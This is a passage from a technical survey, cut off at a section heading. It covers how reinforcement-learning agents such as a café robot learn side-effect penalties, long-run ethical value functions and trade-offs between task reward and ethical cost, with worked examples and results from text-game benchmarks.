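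The robot can ask for feedback in seven formats. Five appear below. The other two are versions of approval and correction in which the person also says whether a side effect is mild or severe.

| Format | What the person does | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves or disapproves of an action | The action is acceptable or not |
| Correction | Replaces a bad action while watching the robot | Every action except the replacement is unacceptable |
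| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The other action is unacceptable |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's own choice is unacceptable if it differs |
| Gaze | Looks at part of the scene | An action that doesn't match her gaze is unacceptable |

The robot first assumes that every action is harmless and then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

1. It groups states with similar features and selects some from each group, taking more from groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions.
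2. It chooses a format and asks about all the selected states in that format.
3. It trains a classifier on the answers to predict whether each action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.

The predictions become penalties of 0, 5 or 10, which the robot combines with the cost of its task when it plans. To choose a format $f$ in round $t$, it looks for the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}$$

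Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in format $f$, and $C(f)$ is the effort it takes. $V_f$ measures how much the robot's model still differed from the feedback after it last learned from that format. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely used, where $n_f$ is the number of past uses and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose a person answers 60% of requests for corrections, the cost is 3, and $V_f$ is 0.1. The first term is then 2.0. For approvals, with a 90% response rate, a cost of 1 and a $V_f$ of 0.6, the first term is 1.5. But if the robot has received eight corrections and one approval by round 10, the second term raises the totals to about 2.5 for corrections and 3.0 for approvals, so the robot asks for approvals.

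Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated tasks: driving through a city without damaging grass, crossing a room without breaking vases, pushing a box around hazards, and playing the Atari game Freeway. The method's side-effect penalties were equal to or lower than those of the alternatives. Corrections alone also worked well with few questions, but someone had to watch the robot constantly.

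Avoiding side effects raised the average cost of the tasks. It was 49.18 in the city, compared with 36.11 for a robot that ignored side effects, and 63.0 in the vase task, compared with 36.0. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since a robot with perfect knowledge of the side effects averaged 51.37 in the city and 54.46 in the vase task.

The table of formats shows that the method can label acceptable actions as harmful. If the café robot plans to ask and the customer demonstrates waiting, the robot will label asking as unacceptable, even if she would not have minded. It will also treat the side effect as severe unless she grades it. Ranking has a similar problem, because a person comparing two safe actions picks one at random and the robot learns that the other is harmful.

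Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that people answer immediately and accurately, which is hard to accept because Yu and colleagues' raters often contradicted themselves. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated the answers in three tasks. In Freeway they used recordings of people's play and gaze, but the "side effect" was the player's own chicken being hit by a car, which is closer to failing the task than to harming someone.

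### Effort, coverage and inspection

| Signal | Human effort | Coverage of new situations | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An explanation for each violation, plus labels for relevant facts | Rules apply wherever the same facts hold, but the agent may need new skills to follow them | High: people can read the rules and rankings |
| Ordinary conduct | No deliberate teaching, but many records | Poor where there are no records of similar situations | Low: probabilities show what is common, not what is wrong |
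| Demonstrations | Complete performances of the task | Good if the chosen features capture the rule | Moderate: people can see which policy is active |
| Chosen questions | A limited number of answers in several formats | Good for states that share the relevant features | Moderate: people can check the predicted penalties, but not the reasons for them |

Ordinary conduct takes the least effort from teachers, but it doesn't help the agent in situations the records don't cover. If the records contain no choices for a state, the formula gives every action the same probability. With four possible actions, each gets 25%, which is too high for a penalty and too low for a bonus, so the agent follows only its task reward.

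Reasons and chosen questions can cover more situations with fewer examples, but the designer has to decide in advance which features matter. The vase robot's classifier, for instance, used only two features, whether a vase was present and whether the floor had carpet. It could apply what it learned anywhere in the room, but had no way to learn that an heirloom matters more than a cheap vase.

Reasons are the easiest signal to correct. A designer can find the rule behind a bad decision and change it without retraining the delivery policy, as long as the robot can still complete its deliveries under the new rule. Reasons suit a café with a few well-understood norms, where staff could agree on the relevant facts. Chosen questions would suit a robot whose designers don't yet know what people will object to. Estimates of effort are uncertain for all four signals because nobody in these experiments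 taught a learning agent in person.

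## When must an agent learn the long-run ethical value of an action?

A robot can do avoidable harm even if a person judges every one of its actions correctly, because an action that hurts nobody may leave the robot with only bad options. To avoid such situations, the robot needs to learn what harm an action leads to later as well as what harm it does immediately.

### Two promises and one drink

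Suppose the café has one bottle of lemonade left and two customers ask the robot for it. If the robot promises it to both, neither has reason to complain yet, so the ethical penalty is 0. At the next step, however, the robot has to break one of the promises, and the penalty is 1. If it refuses one customer straight away, she is slightly disappointed, so the penalty is 0.1, and nothing worse follows.

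| Action | Cost now | Cost at the next step | Long-run cost with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise it to both | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Refuse one customer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The robot makes both promises if it compares the immediate ethical value of its actions, but refuses a customer if it compares their long-run value. A yes-or-no filter that checks only immediate conduct also allows both promises, which leaves the robot with no permissible action at the next step.

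If every state has at least one permissible action, as Alkoby and colleagues assume, a robot with an accurate filter can avoid all impermissible actions by checking each action on its own. It needs long-run ethical values if some states have no permissible action, or if small harms that are each permissible can add up to a large one.

A person can sometimes solve the problem with a better label. If the robot's description of the state includes the bottles left and the promises already made, a customer can mark the second promise itself as unacceptable. This works only if she can foresee the harm. If the harm arrives ten steps later, after choices she can't predict, the robot has to learn for itself which early step led to it.

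### Learning a later cost

The ethical value function satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action now in terms of the values one step later:

$$Q_m^{\pi}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q_m^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate ethical cost, and $s'$ is the next state. The expectation averages over the possible next states, and the sum averages over the actions that the policy $\pi$ might take in $s'$. For the double promise, the equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

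The robot can learn these values without knowing in advance what each action leads to. After each action, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the cost it just received plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next action. Suppose all its estimates start at 0, each update moves the estimate halfway, and the same two customers turn up every evening.

1. On the first evening, it promises the drink to both. The promise costs nothing and the robot expects no trouble, so the estimate stays at 0. It then breaks a promise, and its estimate for doing so rises to 0.5.
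2. On the second evening, it makes both promises again. This time they lead to a state that it associates with a cost, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for promising rises to 0.225.
3. On the third evening, promising looks worse than refusing, so it refuses one customer.

The robot still had to break two promises to learn this.

The choice of discount factor also becomes an ethical one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a broken promise 22 steps away carries a discounted penalty of only 0.098, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for refusing, so the robot would make both promises after all. An agent that acts every 150 milliseconds, as in Mountain Car, takes 22 steps in 3.3 seconds. A fast robot therefore needs a discount factor very close to 1 to give meaningful weight to harm a minute away.

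### Feedback that already includes the future

The cost $c(s,a)$ in the Bellman equation must describe only the present action. A customer who knows that only one bottle is left may object as soon as the robot makes its second promise. Suppose she assigns that promise its long-run cost, 0.9. If the robot treats this as an immediate cost and adds the discounted cost of breaking the promise, it gets 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, twice the correct value.

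This double counting can change what the robot does. If its only alternative to the double promise were to take a bottle back from someone it had already served, a harm of 1.2, it would take the bottle back, even though the double promise is less harmful. The error grows with the number of steps before the harm. When a person rates every action by its discounted long-run harm, and a harm of 1 lies $n$ steps ahead, the robot counts that harm $n+1$ times and gets $(n+1)\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma^n$. For a harm five steps ahead, that is 3.54 instead of 0.59.

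TAMER passes no value back from later states for the same reason. An agent should therefore pass ethical feedback back to earlier states if it covers only immediate effects, as in Multiagent Tetris. If people have already weighed the consequences, the agent should use their feedback unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a model of people's feedback, and it also includes future effects, so an agent should not pass it back either.

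A designer could test whether people's feedback already takes later consequences into account. She might show them two clips of the robot promising a drink to each of two customers, with one bottle on the shelf in the first clip and two in the second, and stop both clips before anyone is let down. If viewers object more to the clip with one bottle, they are looking ahead. Many people would probably look a step or two ahead but not ten, in which case neither rule fits. Asking a narrower question would help, such as whether the action was wrong in itself, whatever happened next.

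Labels from the narrower question also stay accurate for longer. To judge an action by its consequences, a person has to guess what the robot will do afterwards. If the robot later starts buying a second bottle from the shop next door, nobody is let down and her label of 0.9 is out of date. The immediate ethical values of making and breaking a promise haven't changed, and the robot can work out the new long-run value from them.

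### Why two value functions don't add up

Suppose the robot learns a task value function $Q_e$ and an ethical value function $Q_m$, each with Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates an action's value as if the agent will take the best available action at every later step. $Q_e$ then gives the action's value if the robot goes on to do whatever is best for the task, and $Q_m$ gives its value if the robot goes on to do whatever is ethically best, but the robot can't do both when the two differ.

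This can go wrong when there is a shop next door. A robot that cared only about ethics would promise the lemonade to both customers and then buy another bottle at the shop, so the ethical function predicts 0 harm from the double promise. But the real robot also has errands to run, and the trip to the shop takes too long to be worth making, so it will keep breaking promises.

The mismatch can also stop the robot from acting at all. Suppose the effectiveness scores in the queue example are task values, and each unit of ethical cost cancels 2.5 points of task value. Suppose also that the robot has a fourth option, to hesitate, which has no cost and leaves it where it is.

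| Action | Task value | Ethical cost | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Ask to go first | 6 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Wait its turn | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hesitate, if each function assumes its own best next action | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Hesitate, if both functions assume that the robot will then ask | 5.4 | 0.45 | 4.28 |

When the functions are learned separately, the task function gives hesitating a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, based on the robot cutting in next. The ethical function is instead based on the robot waiting its turn next, so it gives hesitating a penalty of 0. Hesitating therefore appears to combine the speed of cutting in with the politeness of waiting, and the robot hesitates. A moment later the values are the same, so it hesitates again. Limiting the ethical penalty instead of subtracting it wouldn't help, since hesitating has a predicted penalty of 0 and would pass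 any limit.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an attractor. In their example, an agent can reach one goal for a reward of $r_1$, reach another for $r_2$, or stay put. Reaching either goal ends the episode, but the separately learned values for staying put add up to $\gamma r_1 + \gamma r_2$. If the two rewards are equal, the agent stays put forever whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The general problem is that adding separate maxima can only overestimate what a single action will achieve:

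$$\sum_j w_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j w_j\, Q_j(s',a')$$

Here $Q_j$ is the value function for objective $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. An ethical penalty enters as a negative reward. With positive weights, the two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every objective. Adding the functions is therefore safe when the same action is best for both ethics and the task, but then the robot hardly needs an ethical function.

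Laroche and colleagues also prove that attractors can't arise if, for every objective, no action is worse than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, but an ethical function rarely will, because cutting in harms someone and standing still usually doesn't.

### One future for both functions

The remedy is older than the name for the problem. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learning process. The subagents don't recommend actions. Each one passes its values for all the actions to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. With one subagent for the task and another for ethics, the café robot would learn as follows:

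1. It looks up the task value and the ethical cost of every action and takes the action with the best combined value.
2. It receives a task reward $r$ and an immediate ethical cost $c$, and observes the new state $s'$.
3. It chooses its next action $a'$ by the same combined rule.
4. It updates both functions using that same action $a'$:

$$Q_e(s,a) \leftarrow Q_e(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma Q_e(s',a') - Q_e(s,a)\big]$$
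$$Q_m(s,a) \leftarrow Q_m(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[c + \gamma Q_m(s',a') - Q_m(s,a)\big]$$

This update rule, called Sarsa, is on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows. If the robot hesitates and then asks, both functions learn what asking leads to, and hesitating ends up with the 4.28 in the last row of the table. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward when every subagent learns with Sarsa, but not when they all use Q-learning.

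Laroche and colleagues show why this works when both functions receive the full state. Adding the separate Sarsa updates, with $a'$ as the action with the highest combined value, gives exactly the Q-learning update for a single agent trained on the combined reward. The two-function robot therefore behaves no better than a robot with one well-chosen score, but it records how much each consideration contributed. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies such separate estimates to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside its value function, and uses them to show designers why an agent fails to learn.

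The proof also requires both functions to share a discount factor, so the equivalence no longer holds if the designer wants the robot to take a longer view of ethics than of its errands. The guarantee of convergence may also fail if the ethical function receives only part of the state. For example, a function that receives information about the people in the queue but not the deadline for the order can't predict what the robot will do next. Laroche and colleagues consider an alternative in which every function assumes random actions from the next step on. This always converges and creates no attractors, but it makes the agent short-sighted.

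The researchers compared these methods in Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with up to 75 pieces of fruit in a maze. Separately maximized values became very unstable as soon as they added noise, whereas values based on the combined policy led to similar scores and remained stable. An earlier study of the same game had found that separate maximization learned faster than several deep learning systems, so the flaw does not ruin performance on every task.

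An ethical value function learned on-policy assumes that the robot will keep behaving the same way. If the designer gives ethical cost more weight or gives the robot a new task, its later actions change and it has to relearn the long-run values. The immediate costs stay valid as long as people's standards don't change, so the robot should carry those from one task to the next, rather than the long-run values.

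### Moral judgments in text adventures

Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark of text adventures built by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a richer setting for delayed consequences than a café. The annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and a grade, such as 3 for murder, 2 for theft and 1 for attempted theft. The annotators marked an action as bad even if a good reason might outweigh it. They also labeled actions without predicting the consequences, which would emerge during play, so an agent could propagate the labels without counting harm twice.

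In these agents, the language model GPT-2 proposes actions, and a network trained with Q-learning estimates how much each would help in the game. The researchers' "artificial conscience" is the learned filter described earlier, which subtracts 10 from the estimated value of any action it flags. This penalty doesn't propagate to the values of earlier actions. The filter's only input is a short sentence consisting of "I" followed by the action. In the café, that input would be "I promise him the drink", which doesn't mention the other customer or the last bottle. The filter was also unreliable, with 63.4% accuracy on a hard set of everyday moral questions.

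*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed the missing context with a moral reasoning model that evaluates an action in its setting. A model given the first promise as context is more likely to flag the second, but it still has to predict the result.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried reward shaping, in which the agent receives a 0.5-point penalty for each immoral action. Q-learning then lowers the estimated value of the earlier actions that led to the penalty. The table compares the results with those of the learned and perfect filters. Without any moral signal, the agent had an immorality score of 3.13 per episode and completed 3.68% of the game.

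| Source of moral judgments | How the agent uses them | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Lowers the value of the current action | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Language model | Lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Annotations | Lowers the value of the current action | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Annotations | Lowers the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

Judging each action alone worked better with either source, but the penalties differed too much for this to show that foresight is useless. Subtracting 10 from an action's value effectively bans it, whereas an agent may still accept a loss of 0.5 in exchange for a larger reward. Hendrycks and colleagues note that only reward shaping takes account of consequences, and they suggest combining the two methods.

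Perfect foresight could have lowered the average immorality score by at most 0.13 more than the perfect filter did. There was more room for improvement in the detective game *Witness*, where the filter reduced the score only from 1.85 to 1.06, although some of the remaining offences may have been unavoidable whatever the agent did earlier. The agents also completed less than 4% of the games, so they had little opportunity to reach the later consequences of their choices. Expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an average immorality score of 14.12.

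### Moral policies and human feedback

An agent can also learn moral behaviour from whole stretches of play. *Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tests MorAL on the same games. MorAL combines a task policy with a moral policy to choose each action. While learning the task, it selects trajectories from its past experience. It then trains on them by self-imitation (copying its own better attempts), with an objective that also rewards moral behaviour. The moral judgments come from a model that can be added to an existing agent.

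Shi and colleagues report that MorAL made more progress in various games than strong earlier methods and behaved less immorally. Imitating whole trajectories gives the agent some protection against double promises, because an evening that includes one also includes the broken promise. But the agent can't tell from imitation which action caused the trouble. If the robot was otherwise considerate that evening, it may copy the promise too.

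MorAL still relies on a model to judge what is moral. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, argue that language models are a doubtful source of moral judgements because human morality is complex, often implicit and dependent on context. Their algorithm, HuMAL, learns a particular person's values from a small amount of feedback while the agent plays. In tests with simulated and real human feedback, it improved task performance and reduced immoral behaviour in a variety of games. It could also adapt to different people's values.

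HuMAL is the closest of these methods to a customer teaching a café robot, because people responded to the agent instead of annotating the game in advance. This makes it more important to know whether their feedback covers an action's later consequences. The Jiminy Cricket annotators left those consequences to play out in the game, but a player who has already finished it may object to taking a lamp because she remembers who will need it later.

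### Counting the morality of future states

Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, object that the artificial conscience is myopic. In their example, a moral first action leads to low reward and many immoral actions, while a mildly immoral one leads to higher reward and less immorality overall. Refusing a customer to avoid breaking a promise has the same structure.

Their agent learns a policy, called the actor, and estimates its task value in the usual way. It also trains a moral network $M$ to minimize

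$$\big|\,c_t + \gamma M(s_{t+1}, \hat a) - M(s_t, a_t)\,\big|^2$$

This is the Bellman equation turned into a prediction error. The actor chooses the next action $\hat a$, so the moral network predicts the results of what the agent will actually do, as Russell and Zimdars's remedy requires. During training, the agent adjusts how heavily predicted immorality counts against an action to keep that immorality near a chosen limit.

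The costs $c_t$ come directly from the Jiminy Cricket annotations, which Hendrycks and colleagues intended only for evaluation. Li and colleagues' agent therefore had much better moral information than one that relies on a language model, so the fair comparison is with the perfect filter. Li and colleagues also reduced the grades to 0 for moral and 1 for immoral, which distorts the long-run sum. Two attempted thefts in a row score 2 on the benchmark and a murder scores 3, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the moral network would learn a cost of 1.9 for the thefts and 1 for the murder. An agent that adds up costs over time needs labels that grade how bad each action is, even though yes-or-no labels are enough for a filter.

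Li and colleagues trained each agent three times and presented the results as curves. Their agent behaved less immorally than the same kind of agent without a moral constraint. It lost no game score in *Suspect*, but the unconstrained agent could score higher in *Zork I* and *Witness*. Li and colleagues also compared their agent with agents that subtract a fixed penalty for immoral actions. Changing the penalty from 5 to 10 affected those agents' immorality more than the same change in starting weight affected their own agent's.

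None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of looking ahead. The unconstrained agent has no moral signal, and the fixed-penalty agent has both a different learning algorithm and a penalty that never adapts. A direct test would train Li and colleagues' agent twice, once as designed and once with the moral network's discount factor set to 0, in games where a harmless choice can later force the agent to commit an offence. If the agent trained as designed avoided more of those offences at the same game score, that would show the benefit of looking ahead.

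An agent that minimizes total cost will also do wrong now to prevent more wrongdoing later. It would break one promise today, at a cost of 1, to avoid breaking two at the next step, at a discounted cost of 1.8. Some people would approve, but others think a promise must be kept even when breaking it would prevent more broken promises, so they would consider the agent's choice wrong. A designer could respect their view by filtering out wrong actions first and using the ethical value function only to choose among the rest. The robot could still refuse the second customer, since a refusal is permissible.

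### What later agents have changed

More recent work divides the moral signal into several parts. *Strategy Masking* (2025) gives an agent a separate expected value for each kind of behaviour and hides some of these values when the agent decides, so a user can change its incentives during or after training. But if the agent learned its values on-policy, a change made after training leaves it with predictions based on its old behaviour. A robot that used to buy a second bottle would keep treating double promises as harmless until it learned the results of its new behaviour.

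*Patronus* (2026), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, replaces the single immorality score in text games with judgments on five dimensions, including harm, cheating and betrayal. A set of weights turns these judgments into penalties, so different weights produce different moral behaviour. A double promise, for example, might count as some betrayal but no harm. The five judgments give more detail about what is wrong with a situation, but they can miss an action's long-run consequences just as a single score can.

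The tests have become more demanding too. MoralityGym, which Rosen, Singh, Gelo and colleagues introduced in 2026, contains 98 dilemmas in the style of the trolley problem and scores morality separately from success at the task. It represents norms as constraints ranked by priority, so an agent can't make up for breaking an important norm by obeying several minor ones. Standard methods from safe reinforcement learning had serious limitations on these dilemmas.

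Language models have also begun to play the games themselves. Li and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (2023), in which GPT-4 could follow social norms while playing but scored lower than a reinforcement learning agent. The University of Technology Sydney's *AAII members research seminar series 4* describes experiments in which language-model agents made more ethical decisions in text games when they reflected on their choices. Such an agent might notice that there is only one bottle before it makes the second promise, and so avoid the harm without learning an ethical value function. But it may not consider how many bottles there are, whereas a robot that learns from experience will find out about the second customer either way, though only after letting someone down.

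## How should the agent choose when the two signals conflict?

Even if a robot knows exactly how effective and how objectionable each action is, the designer has to add a rule that combines the two functions to choose an action. In the café, for example, the most effective action is also the most objectionable, and the action that isn't objectionable at all is the slowest.

### Weights, priorities and limits

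One common rule is a *weighted sum*, effectiveness minus $w$ times ethical cost. The weight $w$ is the number of points of effectiveness the robot will give up to avoid one unit of ethical cost. Cutting in scores $9 - 2w$, asking to go first scores $6 - 0.5w$, and waiting scores 4. The robot cuts in if $w$ is below 2, asks if it is between 2 and 4, and waits if it is above 4. Its behaviour changes abruptly at these thresholds, so raising $w$ from 1.9 to 2.1 switches it from cutting in to asking, while raising $w$ from 2.1 to 3.9 changes nothing. Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man agent changed just as abruptly.

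A *priority ordering*, also called a lexicographic ordering, has no exchange rate between ethics and the task. If ethics comes first, the robot finds the actions with the lowest ethical penalty and takes the one that best serves the task. Only waiting has a penalty of 0, so the robot waits, and it would still wait if asking were worth 600 points instead of 6. The result depends on how finely the ethical function grades conduct. STAR's social filter also puts ethics first, but it treats asking and waiting as equally permissible, so the robot asks.

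The designer can also set a threshold for one objective and maximize the other, an option that *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* mentions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the usual form, a constrained problem in which the agent maximizes the expected sum of one reward subject to limits on the expected sums of others. Suppose asking has an ethical cost of 0.5 and cutting in has a cost of 2. If the limit on expected ethical cost is 0.5, the robot always asks. If the limit is 1, it can sometimes cut in. Cutting in with probability $p$ and otherwise asking has an expected cost of $2p + 0.5(1-p)$, which reaches the limit when $p$ is a third.

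| Rule | What the robot does | Average effectiveness | Average ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w$ below 2 | Cuts in | 9 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, $w$ between 2 and 4 | Asks | 6 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum, $w$ above 4 | Waits | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics first, task second | Waits | 4 | 0 |
| Expected cost of at most 0.5 | Asks | 6 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of at most 1 | Cuts in a third of the time, otherwise asks | 7 | 1 |

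A limit on the average therefore permits occasional violations. If the robot pushes past people on an average of one errand in three, those people have as much reason to object as if it did so on every errand. If the designer wants no single action to cost more than 1, she has to apply the limit to each action separately, and the robot will then always ask.

### Turning a limit into a price

A learning algorithm built to maximize one reward has no place for a limit. The Lagrangian method gets round this by charging the agent for ethical cost and adjusting the price until the agent keeps to the limit. Let $J_e(\pi)$ be the expected effectiveness of a policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected ethical cost, and $d$ the limit. The robot has to solve

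$$\max_\pi J_e(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

For any price $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier, define

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_e(\pi) - \lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi) - d\big]$$

Imagine that an opponent chooses $\lambda$ after seeing the robot's policy and tries to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push $L$ down indefinitely by raising $\lambda$. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent can do no better than set $\lambda$ to 0, which leaves $J_e(\pi)$. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one that solves the constrained problem:

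$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda)$$

If the robot may choose at random among its actions, and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, reversing the order of the two steps gives the same value. The robot can then find the best policy for each $\lambda$ and look for the $\lambda$ at which that policy's value is lowest. For a fixed $\lambda$, $\lambda d$ is constant, so the best policy maximizes the weighted sum with $w = \lambda$. With a limit of 1 in the café, the best value is $9 - \lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 2, $6 + 0.5\lambda$ between 2 and 4, and $4 + \lambda$ above 4. It is lowest at $\lambda = 2$, where it equals 7, the effectiveness of the mixed policy in the table.

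The robot can find this price by trial and error:

1. It acts under its current policy and estimates the average ethical cost.
2. It updates the multiplier, raising it if the cost was above the limit and lowering it if the cost was below:
$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[J_c(\pi) - d]\big)$$
3. It improves its policy for the reward "effectiveness minus $\lambda$ times ethical cost" and starts again.

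Suppose the limit is 1, the multiplier starts at 0, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.6. The robot cuts in, which costs 1 more than the limit, so the multiplier rises in steps of 0.6 to 2.4. The robot then asks, which costs 0.5 less than the limit, so the multiplier falls to 2.1 and then to 1.8, and the robot cuts in again. From then on it repeats a cycle of cutting in once and asking twice, with an average cost of exactly 1. But if training stops when the multiplier is 1.8, the finished robot will cut in every time. To get the intended behaviour, the designer has to train a policy that chooses at random in the right proportions, or save several policies during training and alternate between them.

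Li and colleagues' text-game agent adjusts the weight of predicted immorality in a similar way, and Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, also uses a multiplier. The designer has to choose the limit instead of a weight.

### One hidden reward or several objectives?

Some researchers doubt that the agent needs two functions. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, assume a single "true" ethical utility function that scores everything the agent does. This function is part of the hidden state of the world, so the agent must infer it from what people say and do. This makes ethical learning a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which the agent must act without seeing the whole state and can take actions just to learn more.

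Abel and colleagues illustrate this with *Cake or Death*, a puzzle by Stuart Armstrong. An agent thinks baking people cakes and killing them are equally likely to be the ethical choice. Baking a cake earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people earns 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice earns nothing. The expected value is 0.5 for baking straight away and 1.5 for killing straight away. Asking first carries no penalty and reveals the answer, so its expected value is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the agent asks. In Armstrong's version, the agent maximizes a mixture of possible utilities that changes as it learns, so it may avoid information that would make its goal harder to reach. Abel and colleagues keep the goal fixed, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

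In Abel and colleagues' second example, *Burning Room*, a robot has to fetch an object from a burning room without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The short route through the fire earns a reward of 6.5 if she cares more about the object and −11 if she cares more about the robot. A longer route earns 5.7 either way, and asking her subtracts 0.5. They conclude that the robot should ask. With their figures, though, a robot that finds the two possibilities equally likely would expect (6.5 + 5.7)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6 from asking, slightly less than the 5.7 from the longer route. Even if later rewards are not discounted, asking is better than taking either route without asking only if the robot thinks the probability that she cares more about the object is between 62.5% and about 97%. The robot has no general duty to consult people, and it asks only when it expects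 the answer to add more reward than asking subtracts.

In the café, this approach treats the conflict between effectiveness and ethics as uncertainty about $w$. Suppose the robot thinks $w$ is equally likely to be 1 or 5. If it has to act at once, it uses the average weight of 3, asks to go first, and expects a score of 4.5. If it could learn the weight first, it would either cut in for 7 points or wait for 4, an average of 5.5. The information is therefore worth 1 point. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the hidden function from separate human feedback signals, so an agent with a single reward function could still have an ethical channel. Feedback on that channel would be evidence about the same function, and the agent would not need to learn a second.

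Peter Vamplew, a computer scientist at Federation University Australia, has argued the opposite. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) point out that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to four researchers who had claimed that maximizing a single reward could account for intelligence. Vamplew's group accepts that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but argues that such a combination can't produce every trade-off people might want.

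A proof by Laroche and colleagues implies that the two designs behave identically if the trade-off is a weighted sum with a fixed weight, both signals have the same discount factor, and only the expected totals matter. Without these conditions, the designs can behave differently.

For example, suppose that asking to go first has an effectiveness of 5 instead of 6. Asking beats waiting only if $w$ is below 2, but it beats cutting in only if $w$ is above about 2.67. The robot will therefore cut in or wait at every weight, even if its designer thinks asking is the best compromise. If she instead forbids any action with an ethical penalty above 0.5, the robot asks. Vamplew and colleagues say that options like this lie in concave regions of the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which any gain on one objective would require a loss on another.

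A weighted sum can't enforce a limit on the average either. With a weight of 2, cutting in, asking and every mixture of the two all score 5, so the robot has no reason to cut in exactly a third of the time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes a constrained problem in which every best policy depends on what happened earlier, just as a robot allowed to cut in once a day has to remember whether it already has. No reward based only on the current state and action has the same best policy. The paper also cites a proof by Miura that several rewards together can express strictly more than a single reward can.

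Different discount factors cause a subtler problem. Suppose the weight is 1, and for each step of delay the robot multiplies effectiveness by 0.9 and ethical cost by 0.99. For a queue eight steps away, ethical cost then counts 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times as much relative to effectiveness as it would at the queue. This is above 2, so the robot plans to ask. When it reaches the queue, the weight is back to 1, and it cuts in. To keep to its plan, the robot would need a reward that depends on how long ago it made the plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general result in its title. A non-Markovian reward depends on more than the present state and action.

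A designer can often make the single reward work by adding the missing history to the state, such as a count of the day's violations, but she has to know in advance what the robot should remember.

Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping the objectives separate. An agent that learns about each one separately can adapt almost at once when people's priorities change. It can also explain a decision by describing the trade-off it made and what a different one would have led to. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system keeps its objectives separate and tracks its uncertainty, it can detect that it is uncertain which trade-off people would want, and call someone or shut down safely. This example is a weaker argument against Abel and colleagues'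 approach, because their agent is also uncertain about what people want and can ask them.

Researchers in machine ethics have mostly sided with Vamplew. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review, lists 13 papers that use several objectives, three that use constraints or other safe-learning methods, and two that treat the problem as partly observable. It also reports that researchers usually compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics, so there is little experimental evidence about which rule works best.

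### A weight large enough to guarantee ethical behaviour

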